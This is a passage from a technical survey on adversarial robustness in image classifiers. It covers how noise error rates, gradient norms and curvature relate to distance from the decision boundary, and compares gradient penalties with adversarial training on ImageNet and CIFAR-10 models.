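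Softmax confidence takes even less computation, but it depends on the logit gaps and ignores how steeply they change. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Han and colleagues found no strong correlation between confidence and noise robustness, and only a mild one on networks with a gradient penalty. Confidence did somewhat better in Rossolini's ImageNet results. At κ = 5, the images with a high error rate were mostly ones with low confidence, and confident predictions rarely failed. At κ = 50, many confident predictions failed as well. A low margin is thus a useful warning under nearly random noise, but estimating robustness requires dividing the margin by the gradient norm.

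### From errors in noise back to attacks

The same formula also runs in the other direction. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the error rate μ that a picture suffers under Gaussian noise and solve for the distance to the boundary:

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The gradient does not appear in the formula because the error rate μ already contains the ratio of margin to gradient norm. Suppose a linear classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy versions of a 224 × 224 colour picture at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23 from the clean picture. A typical noise vector has a length of 0.1 × 388 = 38.8, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy picture. The distance to the nearest error depends only on σ and μ, so it would also be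 0.23 for a CIFAR-10 picture with the same values. The noise would have a length of only 5.5, however, because the picture has fewer inputs.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that produced a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most points lay close to the linear prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as close as the error rate in noise predicts, so a strangely shaped decision boundary isn't needed to explain them. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the linear prediction, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

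Individual images can depart much further from the flat-boundary prediction. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy versions at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle", which predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. A targeted PGD attack found one at 0.189, but an untargeted attack reached the label "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of the noisy versions on the wrong side. Unless noise produced "indri" about that often, the "indri" region must be narrow or strongly curved, which could not be inferred from the poodle errors.

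For any network, if a share μ of noisy versions are errors, with μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy version to its nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary attains this limit, and any other shape brings the errors closer. However, the bound applies to distances from noisy images, and an attack usually starts from a clean one.

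### When noise accuracy is informative about attacks

The error rate under random noise is useful evidence of adversarial vulnerability when it is computed for a single image and is large enough to measure, and when the decision boundary is roughly flat at the scale of the noise. An average over the test set is less useful, because a 1% error rate may mean that every image is misclassified in 1% of noise samples or that 1% of images are always misclassified.

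Making no errors under random noise is weak evidence of adversarial robustness. If a linear classifier makes no errors on an ImageNet picture in 700,000 draws of uniform noise of 4/255, its error rate is below about four in a million with 95% confidence, which puts the boundary at an L2 distance of at least 0.04. If the gradient has normally distributed entries, this rules out harmful L-infinity perturbations only up to a thirtieth of one brightness level. Further gains in noise accuracy also add little distance. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the boundary from 0.23 to 0.31. Reaching 0.5, the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10, requires an error rate below three in ten million.

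Noise is still a helpful check on proposed defences because it does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot block it. Ford and colleagues used Gaussian noise to test several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, pixel deflection and random resizing. None of them improved accuracy in noise. A claim that a defence increases the distance to the boundary is suspect if the defence does not improve accuracy in noise.

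The check can also reject a real gain in robustness. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small L-infinity perturbations, apparently because it learned to threshold its inputs, which pushes every pixel value to black or white. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When noise turned random pixels black, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Thresholding is strongly nonlinear, so the formula that links noise to distance does not apply.

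*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing 229 models on seven datasets. It reports that adversarial training improves robustness to both attacks and noise, while training on noise leaves accuracy under strong attacks near zero. Its noise scores count only images that a network classifies correctly without noise, which favours adversarial training because it lowers clean accuracy. The table therefore multiplies each score by clean accuracy to convert it to a share of all test images. It covers ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise with half-widths of 0.03 (close to 8/255) and 0.12.

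| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | near 0% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | near 0% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Under weak noise, the adversarially trained network has the lowest accuracy of the four because it misclassifies more clean images. It beats the standard network only under strong noise. Even then, accuracy under noise does not show which network resists attacks. At a noise level of 0.12, the Gaussian-trained and adversarially trained networks both classify about 80% of images correctly, but under AutoAttack the Gaussian-trained network gets almost none right, while the adversarially trained network gets nearly half.

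## How the measured gradient changes at noisy and attacked inputs

The estimates so far use the gradient at the clean image to forecast the effect of noise or an attack. Many papers instead compute the gradient at the noisy or attacked image, and often report that it is larger than at the clean image. The gradient at the clean image gives the rate at which the output starts to change as the input moves away from that image, and the first-order result of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues uses this gradient. The gradient at an attacked image gives the response to a further change from there, which matters for the next step of PGD or for trying to undo the attack with noise.

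### A logistic model with fixed weights

Take a linear classifier with two classes, weight vector w and margin m = w · x + b. Softmax gives the true class the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−m)). The margin gradient is w everywhere. Since dp/dm = p(1 − p), the chain rule gives the norms of the probability gradient and the loss gradient:

‖∇p‖ = p(1 − p)‖w‖ and ‖∇L‖ = (1 − p)‖w‖.

Suppose the classifier assigns a clean picture p = 0.99, a margin of about 4.60, and FGSM's perturbation limit is just large enough to push p down to 0.01. PGD ends at the same point because the model is linear. With 3,072 inputs and weights of equal size, the attack moves the margin 96 times as far as a typical draw of uniform noise with the same limit on each input, so the margin change under noise has a standard deviation of about 0.096. All norms in the table are in units of ‖w‖.

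| Where we take the gradient | Margin | p | Loss gradient | Probability gradient | Margin gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| Uniform noise, one standard deviation either way | 4.50 to 4.69 | 0.989 to 0.991 | 0.009 to 0.011 | 0.009 to 0.011 | 1 |
| On the decision boundary | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After FGSM or PGD | −4.60 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1 |

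The attack makes the loss gradient 99 times larger, even though the weights are unchanged and the margin has the same slope everywhere in the box. The probability gradient is exactly the same at the attacked input as at the original input, but it would have been 25 times larger if the attack had stopped at the decision boundary.

Noise barely changes any of these numbers. A typical draw moves the loss gradient up or down by about 10%, and the average over many draws rises by only half a percent. The average rises because 1 − p is a convex function of the margin on the correct side of the boundary, so draws that lower the margin increase 1 − p more than draws that raise the margin decrease it. Under overwhelming noise, the average of 1 − p approaches one half, which would make the average loss-gradient norm fifty times its clean value even though the weights are the same.

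A higher loss gradient after FGSM or PGD does not by itself mean that the network is more sensitive at the attacked input, because much of the rise may only reflect the higher loss. Comparisons between networks have the same problem. If an attack leaves the true class with a probability of 0.6 on one network and 0.05 on another, the factor 1 − p in the gradient is 0.40 on the first and 0.95 on the second, so the first will tend to have the smaller gradient simply because it resisted the attack better. The gradient then agrees with adversarial accuracy partly because it already includes the attack's result. Measuring it also requires running the attack, which removes its main advantage as a proxy.

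The clean loss gradient errs the other way and makes a confident classifier look safer than it is. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) estimates an image's distance to misclassification as (ℓ₀ − ℓ)/‖∇ℓ‖, where ℓ is the loss at the clean image and ℓ₀ is the smallest loss at which the label is wrong. In the logistic model ℓ₀ is log 2, so the estimate for the picture above is 0.683/(0.01‖w‖), or about 68/‖w‖. The true distance is 4.60/‖w‖. The formula assumes small perturbations, and here it overestimates the distance by a factor of 15 even though the classifier is linear, only because the loss curves as p falls.

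With more classes, the weights on the logit gradients replace the factor 1 − p. These weights form the vector that *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) calls "prediction - target". Its length is close to zero at a confidently correct image and close to √2 at a confidently wrong one. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) analyzes the loss gradient region by region. Where the network is confident in a wrong class r, the other wrong classes drop out of the sum and the loss gradient becomes ∇z_r − ∇z_y, which is the margin gradient with its sign reversed. The loss-gradient norm after a successful and confident attack is therefore a fair measure of how steep the margin is at that point. At the clean image, softmax shrinks the norm, so the ratio between the attacked and clean norms reflects both this shrinkage and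 any real change in slope.

### How far the gradient turns under noise

Multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change its direction, so in the two-class case the factor 1 − p does not affect the direction. Similarly, *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) keeps only the signs of gradient entries because logit scale and other factors make raw magnitudes incomparable across models.

To study when random resizing helps an attack transfer to another network, Jiang and Chen (2026) define local gradient consistency in *The Scissors Effect*. It is the average cosine similarity between the loss gradient at a clean image and the loss gradients at copies with uniform noise of at most 1/255 added to each pixel value. A score of 1 means that the gradient keeps its direction. Robust models scored between 0.98 and 1.00, while a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 0.85. The table shows some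 of the paper's ImageNet results, from 200 images with five noisy copies each. Repeated runs differ by about 0.02.

| ImageNet network | Training | Consistency | As an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 0.64 | 50° |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 0.98 | 11° |
| ViT-B/16 | standard | 0.90 | 26° |
| ViT-B | adversarial | 1.00 | under 6° |
| ConvNeXt-B | standard | 0.87 | 30° |
| DenseNet-121 | standard | 0.74 | 42° |
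| Swin-B | standard | 0.36 | 69° |

Noise too faint to see rotates the gradient of a standard ResNet-50 by about 50 degrees. Jiang and Chen also estimate how much of the gradient at noisy points is a stable average and how much changes with each draw of noise. The two parts have about equal squared length in the standard ResNet-50, while in the adversarially trained one the stable part's squared length is about 37 times that of the changing part. The norm of a single gradient therefore overstates the slope that persists across the neighbourhood by a factor of about √2 on the standard network and by about 1% on the robust one.

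Consistency separates the adversarially trained models from the others, but it measures linearity rather than robustness. A linear two-class classifier scores exactly 1 however steep it is and however easily FGSM breaks it. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the gradient stays similar across the whole attack budget. In Rossolini's tests at 4/255, the gap between FGSM and twenty-step PGD was much wider on ViT-B than on ResNet-50, even though the standard ViT-B/16 has steadier gradients than the standard ResNet-50. The two papers may have used different trained weights. A more likely reason is that the consistency probe samples random directions at a quarter of that budget, and the function can bend much more along the path of an attack.

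The gap between standard and robust training is wider under stronger noise. In *SAM*, a study of the heatmaps used to explain classifiers, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) took 1,735 ImageNet images that GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and robust versions of both all classified correctly. They computed the gradient of the class probability before and after adding Gaussian noise with a stated parameter of 0.1, and compared the two maps by rank correlation. The average correlation was about 36 times as high for the robust networks. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the average for the ordinary networks must have been below 0.03, which means the noise left the ranking of pixels by importance almost unrelated to the original ranking. If 0.1 is a standard deviation on the scale from 0 to 1, this noise is 44 times as strong as Jiang and Chen's.

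Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, instead search for the worst case, the small perturbation that turns the gradient furthest. They penalize changes to the output, so the prediction mostly stays the same. The score is the distance between the original and perturbed gradients after scaling each to length one. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-50 averaged 0.61 after ordinary training and 0.21 after adversarial training, or very roughly 36 and 12 degrees. For ViT-B/16 the scores were only 0.11 and 0.08, so here too the architecture mattered as much as the training.

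Two other results from Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that a steady gradient is not a reliable sign of adversarial training or of a good classifier. Ordinary training with a well-chosen large learning rate, which used no attacked images, lowered the ResNet-50's score to 0.10, below that of the adversarially trained network. Replacing the activation functions of a trained ResNet-50 with smoother ones lowered the score to 0.00, but accuracy also fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

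Durgule found that the more robust of two networks had the less steady gradient. Both were small, adversarially trained classifiers of clothing pictures, one trained with a budget of 0.1 and the other with 0.2. Under PGD with a budget of 0.2, the first kept an accuracy of 8.35% and the second 68.24%, but the cosine between successive gradients at the first PGD step averaged 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second. Durgule recorded the gradients at a budget of 0.1, where the two accuracies were close, at 73.0% and 75.3%, which weakens the contrast. Durgule suggests that training with the wider budget flattened the loss surface, and on a nearly flat surface the gradient's direction can change widely without doing harm. A low cosine may also mean that the gradients merely misdirect PGD, as Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue for classifiers trained by reinforcement learning in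 *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*.

### Sensitivity near adversarial examples

If a classifier's predictions are unusually unstable near adversarial examples, a little noise should change them. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) tested this in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, while studying defences that add noise to the input or compress it. They define first-order sensitivity as the Euclidean norm of the input gradient and second-order sensitivity as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Both were higher near adversarial examples than at the original images, with Hessian eigenvalues about ten times as large on average.

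The logistic model can also produce a tenfold rise in curvature, so such a rise is not necessarily a property of the network. The only non-zero eigenvalue of the model's loss Hessian is p(1 − p)‖w‖², which is 25 times as large on the decision boundary as at p = 0.99, even though the margin has no curvature. For the Hessian of the probability, the largest absolute eigenvalue anywhere is about ten times the value at p = 0.99. An attack that stops just past the boundary will therefore end at a point with high second derivatives on any softmax classifier.

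The gradient norms that Dziedzic and Krishnan measured also mostly follow the logistic pattern. As they added more Gaussian noise to correctly classified images, the loss gradient for the true class rose smoothly. They also added noise to adversarial images made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The loss gradient for the original class then fell and the one for the adversarial class rose, as both must when the image moves back across the boundary and p recovers. With much more noise, predictions became random and the norms converged.

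One of their results does suggest real steepness. They computed the loss gradient for each of the ten possible labels at 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The original class had the lowest norm at 99% of the clean images, which softmax almost guarantees when the network is confident. At adversarial images, the class the network now predicted had the lowest norm only 1% of the time, and after untargeted attacks the original and adversarial classes had larger gradients than the rest. Softmax alone would not produce this. If all ten logit gradients were perpendicular and equally long, and the two leading classes shared the probability equally, those two would have the smallest loss gradients, 0.71 times the length of a logit gradient compared with 1.22 times for every other class. The logits of the two competing classes must therefore be changing fast relative to each other, which makes sense for an attack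 designed to find the shortest path across the decision boundary.

The best evidence that adversarial images are unstable comes from adding noise to them, not from measuring gradients. Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked networks until their accuracy was zero, keeping the perturbations as small as possible, and then added noise to the attacked images. Well-tuned noise restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 after PGD and about 70% on ImageNet after the Carlini–Wagner attack. This could not happen if the logits were linear, because an adversarial image lies on the wrong side of the boundary and symmetric noise would bring it back less than half the time. The region with the wrong label must therefore curve away around the image and fill less than half of its noisy neighbourhood, much like the narrow failure regions that Rossolini measured. The gradient at the adversarial image can't be used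 to predict this recovery, since any linear extrapolation from it would give a rate below 50%.

Correct labels on clean images were far more stable. Uniform noise with a half-width of 0.03 lowered the CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy only from 93.56% to 92.59%. The instability of adversarial labels also depends on how far the attack goes. When Dziedzic and Krishnan gradually increased the noise on one ImageNet photograph, the prediction changed from the adversarial class to the correct one and then to unrelated classes. As they lengthened the original attack, the range of noise levels that gave the correct label shrank and then vanished.

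Several researchers have tried to use raised gradients to detect attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network, *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* flags an image when the gradient norm of the network's output exceeds 2.45. This flagged 6% of clean images, 96% of PGD images, and all images from the Carlini–Wagner attack and from Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions. If the outputs are probabilities, the formula p(1 − p) predicts this order of detection rates, because the last two attacks stop close to the boundary, where p(1 − p) peaks. The test flagged only 22% of images from a modified Carlini–Wagner attack that also penalised large gradients. This attack found adversarial examples with smaller gradients, but they were further from the original images, at a median distance of 0.81 instead of 0.34.

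Gradient-based detectors also respond to ordinary mistakes. *GraN* (2020), which uses gradient norms, can distinguish noisy images that the network classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. *AdvCheck* (2023) trains its detector without any attacks. It adds random noise to clean images until the network misclassifies them, then uses their gradients at an internal layer in place of gradients from adversarial examples. The detector catches both attacks and misclassified natural images. A raised gradient is therefore better evidence that the prediction is wrong or close to changing than that someone has attacked the image.

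*Gradient Similarity* (2018) measured gradients with respect to the network's parameters and found that their norm was higher at adversarial inputs than at clean ones for every attack except BIM-B, a version of the iterative attack that continues well after the label has changed. A detector has no access to the true label, and if it computes the loss for the predicted label instead, an image misclassified with high confidence has a small loss and a small gradient.

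### A comparison at matched budgets

No published study appears to tabulate gradient norms for the same images after Gaussian noise, uniform noise, FGSM and PGD with matched perturbation budgets. Dziedzic and Krishnan come closest, but they measure the norm under Gaussian noise and after Carlini–Wagner attacks, whose perturbations vary in size from image to image.

Perturbation sizes need careful matching because equal nominal budgets do not produce equal perturbations. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), FGSM and a second L-infinity attack both had a budget of 4/255, but after clipping to valid pixel values, the average Euclidean length of the perturbation was 0.335 for FGSM and 0.082 for the other attack. A fair table would therefore report the measured lengths. For the noise, it is natural to give both distributions the same standard deviation,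 as in the linear example. *Make Some Noise* (2022) did this in experiments on adversarial training and found that the choice of distribution did not seem to alter the results.

Uniform noise is shorter than an FGSM perturbation of the same budget by a factor of √3. Random perturbations of exactly ±8/255, which Goodfellow and colleagues used as a control in training, have the same length as FGSM before clipping and differ only in direction. Including them in the comparison would separate the effect of length from the effect of direction.

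The table should compare a standard and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture on the same correctly classified images. For each disturbance, it should list the true-class probability, the loss-gradient norm, the margin-gradient norm and the cosine with the clean gradient. The runner-up class can change during an attack, so the margin should also be measured between the same two classes throughout. A further row would use Gaussian noise strong enough to lower the true-class probability to its value under PGD. If the loss-gradient norm is the same in this row and the PGD row, it reflects only how wrong the prediction is. If the margin gradients are still larger for the PGD images, the attack has moved them to where the network's outputs change faster with the input.

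## Gradient norms of standard and adversarially trained ImageNet models

The gradient at the clean image works best as a proxy for robustness when used to distinguish adversarially trained models from standard ones. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) compared six published ImageNet models, one standard and one adversarially trained for each of three architectures: ResNet-50 and two sizes of Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. For each model, they averaged the L1 norm of the loss gradient over 10,000 clean validation images and measured accuracy under ten steps of PGD and under AutoAttack, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

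### Six published models

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Mean L1 norm | Mean norm where PGD fails | Mean norm where PGD succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 76.4% | 0.25% | 0% | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 64.0% | 40.0% | 35.0% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | standard | 84.8% | 2.8% | 0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
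| Swin-B | adversarial | 76.9% | 59.3% | 56.2% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L | standard | 86.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L | adversarial | 78.5% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

The adversarially trained models have mean gradient norms 53 to 104 times smaller than their standard counterparts. Any cut-off between 57 and 2,408 would separate the two groups. Among the three robust models, smaller norms also go with higher accuracy under AutoAttack. This is weaker evidence, because three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six. Clean accuracy gives the same order and requires only a forward pass.

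The largest mean gradient norm among the three standard models is 1.6 times the smallest, but all three have zero accuracy under AutoAttack, so there is no difference in accuracy for the norm to predict. Under the weaker PGD attack, a few images are still classified correctly. Swin-B classifies the most correctly despite having the largest mean norm, so Swin-L's smaller gradients don't make it more robust at this budget.

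On the robust models, the mean gradient norm is 7 to 11 times larger for images where PGD succeeds than for images where it fails. But the "succeeds" group must include images that the model misclassified before any attack, because otherwise the two group means do not combine to give the overall mean. These images make up 55% to 60% of the group. The loss gradient tends to be large at a wrong prediction because the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct class, is close to one. The difference in norms therefore partly reflects whether the model's original prediction was wrong.

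The same effect contributes to the ranking. If the robust ResNet-50 had Swin-B's two group averages but kept its own accuracy under PGD, its mean norm would be 49.9 instead of 56.8. About two thirds of the gap between the two models therefore comes from the larger share of images that ResNet-50 misclassifies, and the rest comes from larger gradients within each group.

The smallest gradient norm in the table, 0.030, is the average over the 25 images on which PGD failed against the standard ResNet-50. AutoAttack broke all 25, although judged by gradient norm they would be the safest images in the table. Very confident predictions would explain both the tiny gradients and PGD's failure.

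### How far the slope can be extrapolated

To first order, an L-infinity attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, so the norms in the table should also predict how much damage an attack does. The prediction depends on whether the gradients were taken with respect to pixel values or normalised values. ImageNet models usually normalise each pixel value by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation σ of about 0.225, so a change of ε in the pixel value becomes a change of ε/σ in the normalised value. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use ε/σ in their training formula, which suggests gradients with respect to normalised inputs, but they give no units for the six-model comparison. The predicted rise in the loss at ε = 4/255 is therefore either ε or ε/σ times the L1 norm in the table.

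| Network | Training | Predicted rise if the norm is per pixel value | Predicted rise if the norm is per normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | standard | 47 | 210 |
| ResNet-50 | adversarial | 0.89 | 4.0 |
| Swin-B | standard | 61 | 271 |
| Swin-B | adversarial | 0.59 | 2.6 |
| Swin-L | standard | 38 | 168 |
| Swin-L | adversarial | 0.53 | 2.4 |

The smaller numbers seem more plausible for the robust models, because an average rise of 2.6 would be large for a Swin-B that still classifies 59% of images correctly under PGD. The groups are separated either way. Even if the standard models' norms used pixel values and the robust models' norms used normalised ones, the standard norms would be at least 12 times larger.

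Neither column is a believable forecast for the standard models. A classifier that gives all 1,000 classes the same probability has a loss of log 1,000, or about 6.9. A rise of 61 in the loss would take the true class from near certainty to a probability of around 10⁻²⁷. On Swin-B, the straight-line estimate passes 6.9 at less than half a brightness level, out of the four that the attack may use. The average loss of a standard Swin-B also passes 6.9 early in a PGD attack, so the slope correctly indicates that the model will fail, but it gives no usable estimate of the loss at the end of the attack.

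This also explains why differences among standard models don't matter at 4/255. A standard Swin-B already has zero AutoAttack accuracy at 1/255, so an informative comparison of standard models would need a smaller budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used a budget of about a fifth of a brightness level when they studied how vulnerability grows with image size.

The predicted rises in loss are more plausible for the robust models, but their gradients also change within the perturbation budget. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues divided the largest curvature of the loss at each clean image by the gradient norm. The average ratio was around 10,000 for a standard Swin-B and 2.2 for an adversarially trained one. At a ratio of 2.2, the gradient can change by its own length within a Euclidean distance of about 0.5 if the perturbation follows the most curved direction, while an attack that moves every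 pixel value by 4/255 covers a distance of about 6. Both the loss and the gradient norm of the robust model rose substantially along the path of a five-step PGD attack.

### Early gradient penalties

The six-model comparison can't show whether small gradients make a network robust or merely accompany robustness. A more direct test is to train a network to have small gradients without training it on any attacks. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this method in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. It adds the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient to the training loss. They called it "double backpropagation" because a second backward pass computes how the gradient norm changes with the network's weights.

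Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the penalty as a defence on small images of digits, house numbers and letters. Their networks resisted FGSM examples made on other networks, and at large budgets they generally did better than networks trained on FGSM examples. The penalised networks were still vulnerable to attacks computed on their own gradients. On house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training worked better than either alone. Most of the attacks were single-step, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to a modern evaluation.

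Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed why adversarial training is related to penalising the gradient norm. To first order, an attack of size ε increases the loss by ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient. If half of the training loss comes from clean images and half from the same images after the attack, the combined loss is therefore approximately the clean loss plus ε/2 times that norm. For FGSM, this is approximately equivalent to penalising the L1 norm. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with small ε, the penalty and the matching adversarial training gave nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability.

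Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, worked out what else a network needs at larger budgets. They define ω(ε) as the largest amount by which the true loss can exceed its straight-line estimate for any perturbation up to size ε, at any image. With the negative margin as the loss, an attack of size ε can lower the margin by at most ε‖g‖ + ω(ε), where ‖g‖ is the dual norm of the margin gradient. An image is therefore safe up to ε if

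(m − ω(ε)) / ‖g‖ ≥ ε.

Without ω, this is the ratio of margin to gradient norm, which gives the exact distance for a two-class linear classifier. Because of the correction, a small gradient protects an image only if the margin is also large and the curvature is small.

The inequality is a theorem, but a single backward pass gives a certificate only if the curvature of the whole function is already known. Finlay and Oberman could only estimate the curvature term, ω, by sampling, and their estimates were sometimes too low. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with a squared L1 penalty, the formula gave an upper bound of 55.3% on the error rate at 8/255, but their attacks reached 58.7%.

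The penalty gave mixed results. At 2/255, the penalised network had an error rate of 18.5%, compared with 70.8% for an undefended network and 16.8% for one adversarially trained at that budget. At 8/255, its error rate was 58.7%, compared with 46.0% for a network adversarially trained at 8/255. Training with the penalty took less than half as long as adversarial training. On ImageNet, a penalised ResNet-50 still had a top-5 error rate of 95.9% at 8/255, so the true class was rarely among its five highest-scoring classes.

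### The penalty on an ImageNet transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better results on ImageNet with Swin-B. Starting from a pretrained network, they minimised

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖∇L‖₁

on clean images, with ε = 4/255. If both weights were 1, this would be the first-order estimate of the loss after an L-infinity attack. They compared the result with three-step PGD training from the same starting point.

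| Swin-B training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Mean L2 norm of the loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 28.7 |
| L1 gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 0.31 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 0.31 |

Although trained without attacked images, the penalised network reached 92% of the adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack. Each batch took about 63% as long as in adversarial training. A heavier penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking, since AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack and examples transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct PGD. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a smaller network reached 39.6% with the penalty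 and 42.1% with adversarial training.

This is good evidence that small gradients are more than a by-product of robustness, because the training changed the gradients on purpose while the architecture and data stayed the same. It doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient norm, though, because the average largest curvature also fell, from about a million to 0.79, and by Finlay and Oberman's inequality that should also improve robustness.

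The last column of the table shows a limit of the proxy. The penalised and adversarially trained networks have the same mean L2 norm to two digits, but their AutoAttack accuracies at 4/255 differ by 4.5 points. The L1 norms that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues print beside five example images are also close, averaging 12.4 for the penalised network and 12.2 for the adversarially trained one. Gradient norms can therefore distinguish both networks from standard ones, but not show which of the two is more robust.

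The two networks behave differently away from the clean image. Along the path of a PGD attack, the penalised network's gradient and curvature grow faster than the adversarially trained network's. Its loss also departs more from a straight line under random noise, with an average squared error of 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 0.8 × 10⁻⁵ for adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network overfits to the clean images, where the penalty applies. That would fit the accuracies in the table, where the gap widens from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255.

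*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) replaces the attack in training with a penalty on a few directions in input space, which it recomputes at every step without differentiating with respect to the input. On inputs with 784 values, seven of these directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of adversarial perturbations, while seven random directions accounted for almost none. This later method has the same weakness at large perturbation budgets, where multi-step adversarial training gives substantially better robustness.

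*DREG* (2026) offers another reason why the input gradient may be too coarse a target. A network can have a small gradient from input to output even though individual layers strongly amplify or distort their inputs. In its experiments, penalising the derivatives of each layer consistently gave better results than penalising the input gradient. Amplification within layers affects robustness only if it reaches the output, which might happen when effects that cancel at the clean image stop cancelling a short distance away.

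Theoretical work also covers the opposite direction, from adversarial training to small gradients. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) study networks with one hidden layer. They let the amount of data and the width of the layer grow while the attack budget and the penalty on the weights shrink to zero at matching rates. In this limit, training selects a classifier with the lowest possible loss that, among all such classifiers, minimises the sum of the average dual norm of its input gradient and a measure of complexity. For L-infinity attacks the dual norm is the L1 norm, which favours gradients with many entries near zero. They also found smaller L1 gradient norms after adversarial training in experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

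The theorem applies to a training objective that equals adversarial training only for certain loss functions, and to budgets approaching zero, so it can't be used to predict how small the norm will be at 4/255. It also doesn't imply that every network with a small norm is robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' two robust Swin models also differ in a way the L1 norm alone would not predict. The adversarially trained one has more gradient entries close to zero, mostly in the green colour channel, although its average entry is slightly larger. Penalising the green channel twice as heavily lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

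### Why the activation function matters

The penalty is much less effective on some architectures. ResNet-50 normally uses the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced it with GELU or SiLU, which are similar but smooth functions. They briefly retrained all versions on clean images, then trained each one for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or PGD.

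| ResNet-50 activation | Penalty: clean accuracy | Penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial: clean accuracy | Adversarial: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

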